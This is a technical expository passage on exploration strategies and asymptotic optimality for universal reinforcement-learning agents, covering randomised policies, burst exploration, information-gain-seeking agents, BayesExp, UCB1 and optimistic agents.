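The problem remains even if a small permanent gap is allowed. A policy whose gap in $\mu$ eventually stays below 1/8 must also stop making complete runs, and it then loses at least 1/4 in $\nu$. With a run of this length, the proof excludes only tolerances below 1/8, although Kim and Lee cite the theorem as excluding every tolerance below 1/4.

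### What randomness changes

Lattimore and Hutter's theorem that "no agent can satisfy the strong version" holds only for deterministic policies, as Leike stresses. Their abstract doesn't mention this restriction, but they define a policy as a function from histories to actions, which excludes policies that choose at random.

The proof depends on this restriction just before a run begins. In a deterministic environment, the history so far determines everything a deterministic policy will do, so if a run is coming, the policy's value already includes the full loss from it. If a randomised policy will probably not make the run, as with the random tests of arm B, the possibility of a run lowers its value only slightly.

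Randomising the start of each run is not enough. Suppose that the discount factor is 0.9 and that the policy always finishes a run of three downs once it has started one. After the first down, it is certain to get 0 twice more before it returns to up, so its value in $\mu$ is about 0.405. The gap is then 0.095, and a gap of this size recurs in every run.

The policy has to be able to abandon a run at any step. It could play down at step $t$ with probability $t^{-1/3}$, independently each time, until it gets a reward of 1. The chance of three downs in a row is then roughly $1/t$. These chances sum to infinity, so with probability 1 the policy completes infinitely many runs in $\mu$ and eventually unlocks the better reward in $\nu$. Its gap in $\mu$ is at most half its current probability of playing down. At step one million that probability is 1%, so the gap is at most 0.005, and a run of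 three has about a one-in-a-million chance of starting there. This policy is therefore strongly optimal in $\mu$ and in every version of $\nu$ with a three-step run.

Longer sequences would need a slower decay, and a universal agent doesn't know in advance how long a sequence it needs. The agent in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* still achieves strong optimality over all computable environments by randomising each exploratory step, if its horizon is bounded.

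### When the horizon grows with age

Under geometric discounting, a deterministic policy may be able to achieve weak optimality by exploring less and less often, as in the tests of arm B on a fixed timetable. It cannot do so this way if the effective horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age.

Lattimore and Hutter use discount weights of $1/(k(k+1))$. The total weight from step $t$ onwards is then exactly $1/t$, so half of it falls on the steps from $t$ to $2t-1$. They modify the up/down environments to match this discounting. Up still gives 1/2 in $\mu$, but down now gives 1/4. In $\nu$, after some step $T$, the agent unlocks a reward of 1 for playing down if it starts at some step $t$ and plays down $t$ times in a row. An agent that starts at step one million therefore has to play down for a million steps.

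Consider what such a run costs in $\mu$. During the first half of the run, more than a quarter of the remaining weight still falls on the rest of it, where the agent loses 1/4 at every step. The gap is therefore above 1/16. This first half lasts $t/2$ steps, a quarter of the $2t$ steps that have passed by the end of the run. So at the end of every run, the gap averaged over the agent's whole life is at least

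$$\frac14\cdot\frac1{16}=\frac1{64}$$

Each run takes up half of the agent's steps so far, however rarely the runs occur, so a weakly optimal policy can make only finitely many. If $T$ comes after the last run, the policy never unlocks the better reward in $\nu$. Playing down forever would have value $\frac12\cdot\frac14+\frac12\cdot 1 = \frac58$, while the policy gets at most 1/2. The gap is therefore at least 1/8 at every step after $T$, and the limit of the average gap is also at least 1/8.

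Lattimore and Hutter call it "surprising and unexpected" that an agent sometimes loses even weak optimality if it explores enough to learn the environment. They expected the result to extend to other discount functions but feared the proof would be messy. Leike gives the general theorem, which Lattimore later proved: no deterministic policy is weakly optimal over the computable environments if, for some $\varepsilon$, the ratio of the effective horizon to the agent's age does not tend to zero. The theorem covers all discount weights $k^{-\beta}$ with $\beta > 1$. It doesn't cover the weights $e^{-\sqrt{k}}/\sqrt{k}$, for which the 90% horizon at step one million is about 4,600 steps, less than half a percent of the agent's age.

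A randomised policy can be optimal in mean in these environments. One such policy plays down on the earlier schedule of random stretches between powers of two, and stays with down once it gives 1. This produces runs of the required kind. In $\mu$ the policy makes infinitely many of them with probability 1, although its expected gap goes to zero. The policy is still not weakly optimal, because its average gap returns to at least 1/64 after every run.

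### Why single random actions miss things

The simplest way to add exploration is $\varepsilon$-greedy, which takes the apparently best action most of the time and another action with a small probability $\varepsilon_t$. With $\varepsilon_t = 1/t$, it can fail if the agent has to take even two exploratory actions in a row.

In a version of $\nu$ where two downs in a row unlock the better reward, an agent that regards up as best plays down at both step $t$ and step $t+1$ with probability $1/(t(t+1))$. These probabilities sum to exactly $1/T$ over all steps from $T$ onwards. If the environment changes at step 1,000, the agent therefore has at most a 0.1% chance of ever finding out. If it never does, then with a discount factor of 0.9 it has a gap of at least 0.4 at every step, so it is not even weakly optimal.

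If the exploration rate $\varepsilon_t$ decays more slowly, the agent can explore for more steps in a row. With $\varepsilon_t = 1/\sqrt{t}$, it makes infinitely many pairs of consecutive exploratory actions but only finitely many triples. With $\varepsilon_t = 1/\log t$, it makes infinitely many runs of every fixed length. The timing of exploration also matters, because some opportunities are rare. Cohen and colleagues warn that exploring at rate $1/t$ may miss features of an environment that appear at exponentially growing intervals.

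Suppose, for example, that down gives 0 except at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on. From some step $T$ onwards, taking down at one of these special steps gives a reward of 1 and turns every later reward into 1 as well. The expected number of times that the agent explores at a special step is

$$\frac12+\frac14+\frac18+\dots = 1$$

By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, events whose probabilities have a finite sum happen only finitely often, with probability 1. If $T$ is 1,000, the first useful opportunity comes at step 1,024. The agent's chances of taking this and each later opportunity add up to 1/512, so it misses them all with a probability above 99.8%.

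The agent loses less from these misses than it did from the missed pairs. The gap rises to 0.5 at every special step, which rules out strong optimality and, because a miss is so likely, optimality in mean. But most of the time the opportunity lies far beyond the effective horizon. With a discount factor of 0.9, each missed opportunity adds about 5 to the sum of the gaps. There are 19 special steps in the first million, so the average gap over those million steps is at most about 0.0001. An agent can be weakly optimal without ever finding such an opportunity.

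Slowing the decay further would not restore strong optimality. If the probability of exploring goes to zero on a schedule fixed in advance, there is a step at which it is below 1/2, a later one at which it is below 1/4, a later one still at which it is below 1/8, and so on. In an environment where opportunities arise only at those steps, the agent again explores at only finitely many of them. This environment is computable if the schedule is. Cohen and colleagues also note that, however slowly exploration decays, there may be events too rare for it.

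The remaining option is to explore at a constant rate, as Kim and Lee's agent AIQI does. AIQI predicts the future reward of each action directly, without a model of the environment, and takes a uniformly random action with a fixed probability $\tau$. Its chance of taking an opportunity therefore stays constant, however rare the opportunities are. But the random actions also cause a permanent gap. In the original $\mu$, they make AIQI play down with probability $\tau/2$ even when it knows that up is better, which reduces its reward by an average of $\tau/4$ per step. To keep this loss to 0.01, $\tau$ must be 0.04, and the chance of three random downs in a row is then one in 125,000. Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings, AIQI's gap eventually stays below any chosen $\varepsilon > 0$, but it does not go to zero.

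### Exploring in random bursts

*On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (Daniil Ryabko and Marcus Hutter, 2008) had already described an agent with explicit, extended exploration phases. In each phase, the agent follows the policy that would be best if some alternative hypothesis were true. These phases eventually eliminate the false hypotheses that come before the true one in the agent's list.

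Lattimore and Hutter built the first agent with a proof of weak optimality in all deterministic computable environments. The agent keeps a list of these environments. At each step it finds the first one on the list that is consistent with the entire history and takes the action that would be optimal if this hypothesis were true. But at step $n$ it also has a probability of $1/n$ of starting a burst of exploration that lasts about $\log n$ steps. During a burst it ignores its hypothesis and chooses between its two actions by tossing a fair coin at every step. (The construction extends to any finite number of actions.)

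The bursts grow because the agent cannot know how long its experiments need to be. It must look further ahead to detect a smaller gap, so no fixed length is enough for every gap. Logarithmic growth eventually exceeds any fixed length while keeping total exploration small. Lattimore and Hutter expected the same design to work for horizons that grow at most logarithmically with the agent's age, if the length and frequency of the bursts are suitably adjusted.

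The proof for geometric discounting first shows that the agent changes hypothesis only finitely many times. A contradicted hypothesis stays contradicted, so the agent only ever moves down the list, and it cannot move past the true environment $\mu$, which the history never contradicts. The hypothesis $\rho$ it settles on may not be $\mu$, but it agrees with everything the agent ever sees.

Suppose now that the optimal policy for $\rho$ performs badly in $\mu$, meaning that its average gap does not go to zero. Call a step bad if its gap is at least $\delta$. Then, for some $\delta > 0$, at least a fraction $\delta$ of the steps so far are bad at infinitely many times. If such a time $n$ comes long enough after the last one counted, there have been close to $\delta n$ new bad steps since then. Each had a chance of at least $1/n$ of starting a burst, so they add nearly $\delta$ to the sum of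 these chances. This happens infinitely often, so the sum is infinite and, with probability 1, infinitely many bursts start on bad steps.

On a bad step, $\rho$ must be wrong about something that the agent could observe within a fixed number $h$ of steps. If $\rho$ were right about the consequences of both its own optimal policy and $\mu$'s, then $\mu$'s would have a higher value under $\rho$ too, and the first policy would not be optimal for $\rho$. So some sequence of $h$ actions would produce an observation or reward that contradicts $\rho$. The coin tosses of a sufficiently long burst match this sequence with probability $2^{-h}$, which may be tiny but does not shrink over time under geometric discounting. With infinitely many attempts, the agent succeeds with probability 1, and the history then contradicts $\rho$. This is impossible, because $\rho$ is consistent with everything the agent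 observes. The policy that is optimal for $\rho$ must therefore be weakly optimal in $\mu$.

The bursts must also take up few enough steps. The expected number of exploratory steps among the first $n$ is about $(\ln n)^2/2$, a vanishing fraction of $n$. This fraction still goes to zero if we also count every step with a burst coming up within the horizon. At all other steps the agent follows the policy for $\rho$ throughout the horizon, so its value is almost the same as that policy's, and its average gap goes to zero too.

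This agent cannot be strongly optimal. *Optimistic Agents Are Asymptotically Optimal* points out that there is no time after which it acts optimally at every step, because it has infinitely many long exploration phases. The agent would also tend to miss an opportunity that exists only at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on, since the chance that an exploration phase covers step $2^n$ is roughly $n/2^n$, and these chances have a finite sum. The proof only has to rule out errors that keep taking up a noticeable fraction of the agent's time.

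The agent's design also shows that deterministic policies can be weakly optimal. Lattimore and Hutter make the agent deterministic by replacing its coin tosses with a fixed sequence of bits that passes every computable test for randomness. No program can generate such a sequence, which is consistent with their theorem that no computable deterministic policy is weakly optimal in this class.

The restriction to deterministic environments matters more for the proof, because it means a single unexpected reward is enough to discard a hypothesis. In a stochastic environment, the same reward might be due to chance, so the agent would need another way to decide which hypotheses to drop. Lattimore and Hutter thought the 2008 method could be adapted for this, though they expected the analysis to be "messy and complex".

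### How long the guarantee can take

In its first million steps, the burst agent starts about 14 bursts on average, since $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/10^6 \approx 14.4$, and spends about 95 steps exploring. Bursts become rarer over time. After step one million, the chance that no new burst starts before step two million is one half, and the chance that none starts before step ten million is one in ten. Another burst is certain to start eventually, but the expected wait for it is infinite.

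Whether this is enough depends on how hard it is to expose the agent's mistake. A burst at step one million lasts about 14 steps. In the first up/down example with a discount factor of 0.9, the agent needs only three downs in a row. Fourteen coin tosses contain such a run about 65% of the time, so one or two bursts will probably be enough.

Suppose instead that the agent must get 23 actions in a row exactly right. Lattimore and Hutter's proof uses this number for a horizon of 22 steps because it includes both ends of the interval. Starting from a given step, the coin tosses match the required sequence with probability $2^{-23}$, or about 1 in 8.4 million. No burst is long enough to contain the sequence until $\ln n$ reaches 22, at about step 3.6 billion. The expected number of bursts grows only with the logarithm of time, so 8.4 million bursts would take about $e^{8.4\text{ million}}$ steps,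 a number with more than 3.5 million digits.

The agent may never need such a burst, since the first consistent hypothesis on its list may already be good enough. If it does need one, the proof gives no limit on how long it might have to wait. The coin tosses add to the delay because they don't depend on what the agent already knows. A burst is as likely to repeat a particular experiment with a known result as to carry out the one experiment that would expose the mistake.

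## How can an agent measure what it still has to learn?

An agent that chooses its experiments deliberately can avoid bursts of exploration on questions it has already settled. To do this, it has to estimate how much it is likely to learn from an action before taking it. A Bayesian agent can make this estimate using its posterior, which gives the probability it assigns to each hypothesis, and its mixture, which predicts what each action might reveal.

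### Counting information in bits

Suppose that an agent with history $h$ goes through some further experience $h'$, which may last one step or many. The information gain is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the agent's posterior after the experience from its posterior before:

$$\mathrm{IG}(h' \mid h) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid hh')\,\log_2\frac{w(\nu \mid hh')}{w(\nu \mid h)}$$

The gain is zero if the experience leaves every probability unchanged, and positive otherwise. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. The agent can't know the gain in advance, but it can average over the experiences that its mixture predicts. The expected gain from following policy $\pi$ for the next $m$ steps is

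$$V^{\pi}_{\mathrm{IG}}(h) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\xi}\left[\mathrm{IG}(h' \mid h)\right]$$

Suppose an agent considers two environments, X and Y, equally likely. One action turns on a light, which is red in X and green in Y. Either colour raises the probability of the real environment from 1/2 to 1, a gain of $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit. Another action tosses a coin that is fair in both environments. The agent can predict the coin no better than the light, so either result carries 1 bit of surprise. But its beliefs are still 50/50 afterwards, so it has gained no information about its environment.

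Now suppose that the agent already gives X a probability of 90%. A red light would raise this to 100%, a gain of only $\log_2(1/0.9) \approx 0.15$ bits. A green light would yield $\log_2(1/0.1) \approx 3.32$ bits, but the agent gives it a chance of just one in ten. The expected gain is

$$0.9 \cdot 0.15 + 0.1 \cdot 3.32 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}$$

Leike and *AIXIjs* instead define information gain as the fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs. This entropy, $\mathrm{Ent}(w) = \sum_\nu w(\nu)\log_2\frac{1}{w(\nu)}$, measures the agent's uncertainty about its environment. It is 1 bit at 50/50, 0.47 bits at 90/10 and zero when the agent is certain. The two definitions can disagree about a single result. If the light shows the wrong colour one time in ten, a green light moves the agent from 90/10 to 50/50. The divergence is 0.74 bits, but the entropy has risen by 0.53 bits because the agent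 is less certain than before. The two definitions agree on average over both colours, and the faulty light has an expected gain of 0.21 bits.

The expected gain can also be written in terms of predictions, in an identity that *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* takes from earlier work:

$$V^{\pi}_{\mathrm{IG}}(h) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h)\,\mathrm{KL}_m\!\left(\nu^{\pi} \,\|\, \xi^{\pi}\right)$$

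Here $\mathrm{KL}_m(\nu^\pi \| \xi^\pi)$ measures how badly the mixture would predict the next $m$ steps under $\pi$ if $\nu$ were the true environment. An experiment is therefore informative to the extent that the agent's hypotheses assign different probabilities to its outcomes. Tossing the coin teaches the agent nothing, because every hypothesis assigns the same probabilities to heads and tails.

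### Seeking surprise or seeking information

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), Laurent Orseau made learning the agent's only goal. He did not regard AIXI as fully autonomous because it depends on a teacher to define its rewards, which a knowledge-seeking agent does not need. *AIXIjs* adds that once someone has chosen the hypotheses and the prior, knowledge is an objective quantity, unlike an arbitrary reward signal.

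Orseau's entropy-seeking agent maximises expected surprise, where an experience with probability $p$ under the mixture has surprise $\log_2(1/p)$. This works when no hypothesis involves chance. An experience then eliminates every hypothesis that failed to predict it and multiplies the probability of each remaining hypothesis by $1/p$. The information gain is therefore also $\log_2(1/p)$, so maximising expected surprise also maximises expected information gain.

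When hypotheses do involve chance, expected surprise has two parts:

$$\text{expected surprise} = \text{expected information gain} + \text{expected noise}$$

Noise is the unpredictability that would remain if the agent knew its environment. When the agent's beliefs are split 90/10, the faulty light gives 0.68 bits of surprise, of which 0.21 are information and 0.47 are noise. The working light gives 0.47 bits, all information, and the coin gives 1 bit, all noise. An entropy-seeking agent therefore prefers the coin to either light, and it will keep preferring it because a fair coin never becomes predictable. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau acknowledged that the agent can become addicted to noise and "may stare at a detuned TV screen forever".

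*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) found a related failure that occurs without random observations. Some programs stop producing output, so the probabilities in a universal mixture can add up to less than 1. In the paper's example, action α has a 10% chance of producing an observation that tells two environments apart, and action β has a 50% chance of producing an observation that is the same in both. Otherwise the environment ends. The formula for expected surprise gives about 0.43 bits for α and 0.5 bits for β, so the agent chooses β and learns nothing. Rescaling the mixture so that its probabilities sum to 1 corrects this, giving 1 bit for α and zero for β.

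Rescaling doesn't help with the coin. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter solved that problem in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (2013) by making the agent maximise expected information gain instead of surprise. Their agent ignores the coin and prefers the working light to the faulty one. They also proved that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, which a Bayes-optimal agent may never learn to do. The explanation depends on the total information available to gain.

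### Why the information runs out

On average, each bit of information the agent gains lowers its entropy by one bit. The entropy starts at $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$ and can't fall below zero, so if $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$ is finite, the agent can expect to gain at most $\mathrm{Ent}(w)$ bits in its lifetime.

Suppose that the agent explores in separate phases and completes each plan it starts. Let $N$ be the number of phases whose expected gain, at the moment they begin, is greater than some fixed $\varepsilon$. Each uses up more than $\varepsilon$ of the total on average, and whatever the agent learns between phases can only use up more. Hence

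$$\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}[N] \le \mathrm{Ent}(w), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{\xi}[N] \le \frac{\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{\varepsilon}$$

If the agent starts with two equally likely environments, it has 1 bit of information to gain. It can then expect at most 10 phases in which the expected gain is more than a tenth of a bit.

This expectation is an average over all the agent's hypotheses. The true environment $\mu$ contributes a share $w(\mu)$ to the average and no other share is negative, so $w(\mu)\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[N] \le \mathbb{E}_{\xi}[N]$. In the true environment, therefore,

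$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[N] \le \frac{\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{\varepsilon\, w(\mu)}$$

With two environments, this raises the limit from 10 phases to 20. With 1,024 equally likely environments, the agent has 10 bits to gain and at most 100 phases on average, but the limit for any particular environment is 102,400. That limit is finite but pessimistic, since it allows for all the exploration happening in the one environment that is real.

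A prior over infinitely many hypotheses can have infinite entropy, even though its probabilities sum to 1. For example, suppose group $k$ contains $2^k$ equally likely hypotheses and has a total probability proportional to $1/k^2$. Picking out one member of the group takes $k$ bits, so group $k$ adds an amount of order $1/k$ to the entropy, and the sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ grows without bound. The usual universal prior, with weights of $2^{-K(\nu)}$, also has infinite entropy. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* instead uses weights proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)(1+\delta)}$ for some $\delta > 0$. This gives long programs slightly less probability, which is enough to make the entropy finite.

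### Learning about actions not taken

Consider an information-seeking agent that makes the most informative plan for the next $m$ steps, carries it out, and then makes another. Because the total gain is limited, the expected gain of its plans must shrink to zero with probability 1. Each plan was the best one available, so eventually no policy at all has much to teach the agent. For every policy $\pi$, including those it never follows,

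$$w(\mu \mid h)\,\mathrm{KL}_m\!\left(\mu^{\pi} \,\|\, \xi^{\pi}\right) \;\le\; V^{\pi}_{\mathrm{IG}}(h) \;\le\; V^{*}_{\mathrm{IG}}(h) \;\to\; 0$$

where $V^{*}_{\mathrm{IG}}$ is the expected gain of the best plan and $h$ is the history at the start of a plan. The left side is a single term of the sum over hypotheses given earlier, so it can't exceed the whole sum.

In the true environment, the expected next value of $1/w(\mu \mid h)$ always equals its current value. A positive quantity with this property converges to a finite limit with probability 1, so the agent's weight on the true environment, $w(\mu \mid h)$, stays above some positive number. Since the left side goes to zero, the prediction error $\mathrm{KL}_m$ must go to zero for every policy.

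If the agent still predicted the results of some untried action badly, trying it would be informative, so the agent would try it. A Bayes-optimal agent does not seek information for its own sake. In the first two-armed example, it did not try arm B when it gave the good possibility a probability of 5%, although one pull would have yielded 0.29 bits of information. An information-seeking agent would pull B at once, because pulling A would give it no information.

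It would also have no reason to stay with B if B turned out to give a reward of 1. Once it knows its environment, every action is worth zero to it, whatever the reward. An agent that is supposed to collect reward needs a rule for when to stop learning and use what it knows.

### BayesExp

Lattimore, in *Theory of general reinforcement learning*, a doctoral thesis from 2013, combined the information-seeking agent with the Bayes-optimal one. His agent, BayesExp, does not add information to reward. It alternates between pursuing one and pursuing the other. The designer chooses a threshold $\varepsilon_t$ that falls towards zero as the agent ages, and at step $t$ the agent does the following:

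1. It calculates the highest expected information gain that any policy offers over the next $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps, the effective horizon for $\varepsilon_t$.
2. If this gain exceeds $\varepsilon_t$, it follows the most informative policy for all $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps.
3. Otherwise, it takes one Bayes-optimal action.

It then repeats the procedure from its new history. As $\varepsilon_t$ falls, the agent pursues smaller amounts of information and looks further ahead for them.

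The Bayes-optimal agent gave up on arm B, which might improve, after a failed trial at step 100. BayesExp explores again in the same situation because its threshold falls over time. With the same prior, a discount factor of 0.9 and a threshold of $\varepsilon_t = 1/\sqrt{t}$, the chance that B has started giving rewards by step 400 is about 0.7%, and a single pull has an expected information gain of 0.06 bits. This exceeds the threshold, which is then 0.05, so BayesExp begins a new exploration phase by step 400 at the latest. A phase that starts at step 400 lasts 29 steps.

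If B still yields no reward, the agent expects to learn less from another trial than it did before, so it waits longer before testing B again. But the chance that B has improved since the last trial is never zero, so the threshold eventually falls below the expected information gain again. With a threshold fixed at 0.05 bits, the agent would eventually stop testing B forever, as the Bayes-optimal agent does.

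BayesExp can also carry out a long experiment, such as one exact sequence of 23 actions, much sooner than the agent that explores by tossing coins. It plans the sequence if one of its hypotheses implies that the sequence matters. Even if that hypothesis has a probability of only one in a million, testing it has an expected gain of about 0.00002 bits. With the same threshold as before, that gain is enough to start an exploration phase from about step 2.2 billion, once the agent has no better experiment to run.

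### When BayesExp is weakly optimal

Lattimore proved that BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, including those that involve chance. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* states the condition on the threshold as

$$\varepsilon_t \to 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{H_t(\varepsilon_t)}{t\,\varepsilon_t} \to 0$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ never increases. The second requirement comes from the limit on the number of phases. Every phase up to step $t$ began with an expected gain above $\varepsilon_t$, because the threshold was at least that high at the time. If phases get longer with age, none has lasted more than $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps. The expected fraction of time spent exploring is therefore at most

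$$\frac{1}{t}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{\varepsilon_t\,w(\mu)}\cdot H_t(\varepsilon_t) \;=\; \frac{\mathrm{Ent}(w)}{w(\mu)}\cdot\frac{H_t(\varepsilon_t)}{t\,\varepsilon_t}$$

The first factor on the right is a constant, so the fraction goes to zero if the second factor does. (This covers the average over possible histories. Weak optimality requires the same with probability 1, which takes more work.)

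The threshold $\varepsilon_t$ must fall, but not too fast. With a discount factor of 0.9 and $\varepsilon_t = 1/\sqrt{t}$, the horizon at step one million is 66 steps, and the ratio in the condition is 0.066. At step 100 million, the horizon is 88 steps and the ratio is below 0.009. For an agent with two equally likely hypotheses, exploration takes up, on average, at most 13% of the first million steps and at most 1.8% of the first 100 million. With $\varepsilon_t = 1/t$, the ratio equals the horizon, which grows without limit, so the argument fails.

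The slower threshold $\varepsilon_t = t^{-1/4}$ satisfies the condition for the discount weights $e^{-\sqrt{k}}/\sqrt{k}$, whose horizon grows roughly as the square root of age. No threshold satisfies it for the weights $1/(k(k+1))$, because their horizon, $t(1/\varepsilon_t - 1)$, is longer than the agent's age as soon as $\varepsilon_t$ drops below 1/2. This agrees with the theorem that no deterministic policy can be weakly optimal when the horizon grows in proportion to age. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* reports that horizons growing more slowly than the agent's age are necessary and sufficient for weak optimality. BayesExp, which is deterministic, is therefore weakly optimal whenever any deterministic agent can be.

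Rare exploration would be useless if the agent acted on false beliefs the rest of the time. BayesExp avoids this by exploiting only when no policy is expected to yield more than $\varepsilon_t$ bits of information over the horizon. The mixture's prediction error is then at most $\varepsilon_t / w(\mu \mid h)$ for every policy, by the inequality used for the information-seeking agent, and this bound goes to zero. Cohen and colleagues describe the agent as having approximately accurate beliefs about all action sequences whenever it is not exploring.

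Suppose the true environment has a posterior probability of 1/2 and $\varepsilon_t$ is 0.001. The prediction error is then at most 0.002 bits for any policy. By Pinsker's inequality, the mixture's probability for any event within the horizon is off by at most $\sqrt{0.002 \cdot \ln 2 / 2} \approx 0.026$. The agent's estimate of a policy's value is off by at most this plus 0.001 for rewards beyond the horizon. In the worst case, the agent overestimates the policy it chooses by about 0.027 and underestimates the best one by as much, so it loses about 0.055. The Bayes-optimal policy, which could be arbitrarily poor for an agent that always followed it, is therefore close in value to the best policy at these moments.

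The theorem needs both parts. An agent that only seeks information forms accurate beliefs but doesn't use them to collect reward, while the Bayes-optimal agent in Orseau's proof never corrects its false beliefs.

BayesExp follows the Bayes-optimal policy only until its next exploration phase. If a phase is likely to start soon, the value of its actual policy may be well below that of the Bayes-optimal one. This can happen at only a small fraction of steps, because exploration phases are infrequent, so the value gap vanishes on average over time. The gap may not vanish altogether, because the agent ignores reward for a full horizon whenever a phase begins. In environments that can always contain something undiscovered, such as the one with arm B, phases begin infinitely often.

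### Paying for information the agent cannot use

Unlike AIXI, BayesExp values information even if it can never lead to more reward. If a panel in its environment displays an unknown 20-bit serial number that has no effect on anything else, BayesExp will give up reward to read it. The amount of information to be gained is finite, which keeps such exploration from ruining the agent's long-run average reward, but the limit can be enormous. It contains the factor $1/w(\mu)$, which for an environment with a 100-bit program is at least $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. The theorem therefore guarantees that exploration becomes rare but gives no useful estimate of when.

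*Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) describes a later version of BayesExp that does better for a finite list of $K$ environments. This version considers only policies that are optimal for the mixture or for some hypothesis still on its list. It measures disagreement by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two forecasts give to the same event. Lattimore and Hutter avoid the Kullback-Leibler divergence because it has no upper limit, which "somewhat surprisingly leads to weaker results".

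This agent starts a phase when some hypothesis differs from the mixture by more than a fixed $\varepsilon_1$ under one of these policies. It then follows that policy for a whole horizon. For each hypothesis it keeps a running total of the squared distances, and it discards any hypothesis whose total exceeds $\ln(K/\delta_1^2)$. The mixture soon learns to predict the true environment well, so the agent keeps the true environment with probability at least $1-\delta_1$. Every phase adds at least $\varepsilon_1^2$ to the total of some remaining hypothesis, so the number of phases is at most about

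$$\frac{K}{\varepsilon_1^2}\ln\frac{K}{\delta_1^2}$$

Here the limited quantity is the disagreement the agent will tolerate, rather than entropy, and the limit holds for every possible history instead of on average. Lattimore and Hutter use this limit to bound the total number of steps at which the agent performs badly. With 10 environments and a discount factor of 0.9, their theorem implies that, with probability at least 90%, the value gap exceeds 0.05 at no more than about 720 million steps. This is a large number for such a small problem, but they also prove that, for some lists of $K$ environments, no algorithm can improve the bound's growth with $K$, the horizon and the required accuracy by more than a logarithmic factor. The bound grows slightly faster than $K$, so it gives no guarantee for a universal agent, whose list of environments is infinite.

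## Does it work to add a bonus to the reward?

BayesExp alternates between seeking information and seeking reward. A simpler method, common in practice, adds a bonus to the reward for anything the agent knows little about and has the agent maximise the sum.

### Counting visits

The bonus usually shrinks with the number of times the agent has tried something. UCB1, a standard rule for bandits from 2002, gives arm $i$ at step $t$ the score

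$$\hat r_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}}$$

where $\hat r_i$ is the arm's average reward so far and $n_i$ is the number of times the agent has pulled it. The agent always pulls the arm with the highest score.

Suppose two arms pay either 1 or 0 at random. After 100 steps, the agent has pulled the first arm 90 times for an average of 0.6, and the second 10 times for an average of 0.4. The second arm may just have been unlucky: an arm that pays 70% of the time has about a 5% chance of doing this badly in ten pulls. The scores are

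$$0.6+\sqrt{\frac{9.21}{90}} \approx 0.92 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.4+\sqrt{\frac{9.21}{10}} \approx 1.36$$

so the agent pulls the second arm. If its average stays at 0.4, it takes another 25 pulls for its score to fall below the first arm's. The agent never drops the second arm for good, because $\ln t$ keeps growing and so does the bonus of any arm it neglects. But the growth is slow. If the averages stay the same, the second arm gets only about 660 of the first million pulls.

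The score is also a confidence bound. For a given number of pulls, the chance that an arm's true average lies above its score is at most $t^{-4}$, or one in 100 million at step 100. UCB1 therefore treats each arm as if it were about as good as the evidence allows.

The same approach works in finite Markov decision processes, where the agent can count how often it has tried each action in each state. R-max assumes that every action gives the maximum reward until the agent has tried it often enough. MBIE uses confidence bounds instead. According to *Directed Exploration in PAC Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018), both limit the number of badly chosen actions, and ignoring logarithmic factors, this limit grows with the number of actions and the square of the number of states. Neustroev and de Weerdt observe in *Generalized Optimistic Q-Learning with Provable Efficiency* that every provably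 efficient method then known for learning without a model of the environment also relied on optimism.

In a general environment, no history occurs twice. Every action therefore has a count of zero after the current history, so a count-based bonus is the same for every action. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, give this lack of repetition as the reason why estimates based on repeated visits fail here.

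Counting something coarser can mislead the agent. In the earlier environment, up gives 0.5, down gives 0, and three downs in a row unlock a better reward after some step $T$. If the agent uses UCB1 and counts only how often it has chosen each action, it chooses down about once every 90 steps by step 1,000, and the gaps keep growing. Each down raises the count and shrinks the bonus, so the agent never makes the three downs in a row that would unlock the better reward.

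### Acting on the most favourable hypothesis

Optimism doesn't require counts. It requires a set of hypotheses and a way to tell which of them the evidence still allows. The agent in *Optimistic Agents Are Asymptotically Optimal* keeps a set $\mathcal{M}_t$ of hypotheses compatible with its history. It finds the hypothesis under which it could obtain the highest value and follows the optimal policy for it:

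$$(\pi^{\circ},\nu^{\circ}) = \arg\max_{\pi,\;\nu\in\mathcal{M}_t} V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$$

In the first two-armed example, arm A is worth 0.5, and arm B either always gives 1 or always gives 0. The Bayes-optimal agent ignored B if it assigned a 5% probability to B giving 1. The optimist pulls B whatever the probability, because B might give 1. If B gives 0, the optimist rules out the good hypothesis and goes back to A.

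Suppose that the list contains $N$ deterministic environments, including the true one, $\mu$. While the agent follows $\pi^{\circ}$, one of two things happens. Either some observation or reward differs from what $\nu^{\circ}$ predicts, and the agent eliminates $\nu^{\circ}$, or everything happens as predicted forever. In the second case the agent really does get the value it expected, and

$$V^{\pi^{\circ}}_{\mu} = V^{*}_{\nu^{\circ}} = \max_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}_t} V^{*}_{\nu} \;\ge\; V^{*}_{\mu}$$

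because $\mu$ is still in the set. The agent therefore acts optimally even if $\nu^{\circ}$ is false. It can be disappointed at most $N-1$ times, since each disappointment removes a hypothesis and $\mu$ always remains. After the last one, its value gap is exactly zero.

The proof also needs the chosen hypothesis to remain the most favourable one until an observation contradicts it, which is true under geometric discounting. If another hypothesis predicted more total discounted reward from a later step onward, it would also have predicted more from the start, because both hypotheses would have predicted the same rewards up to that step.

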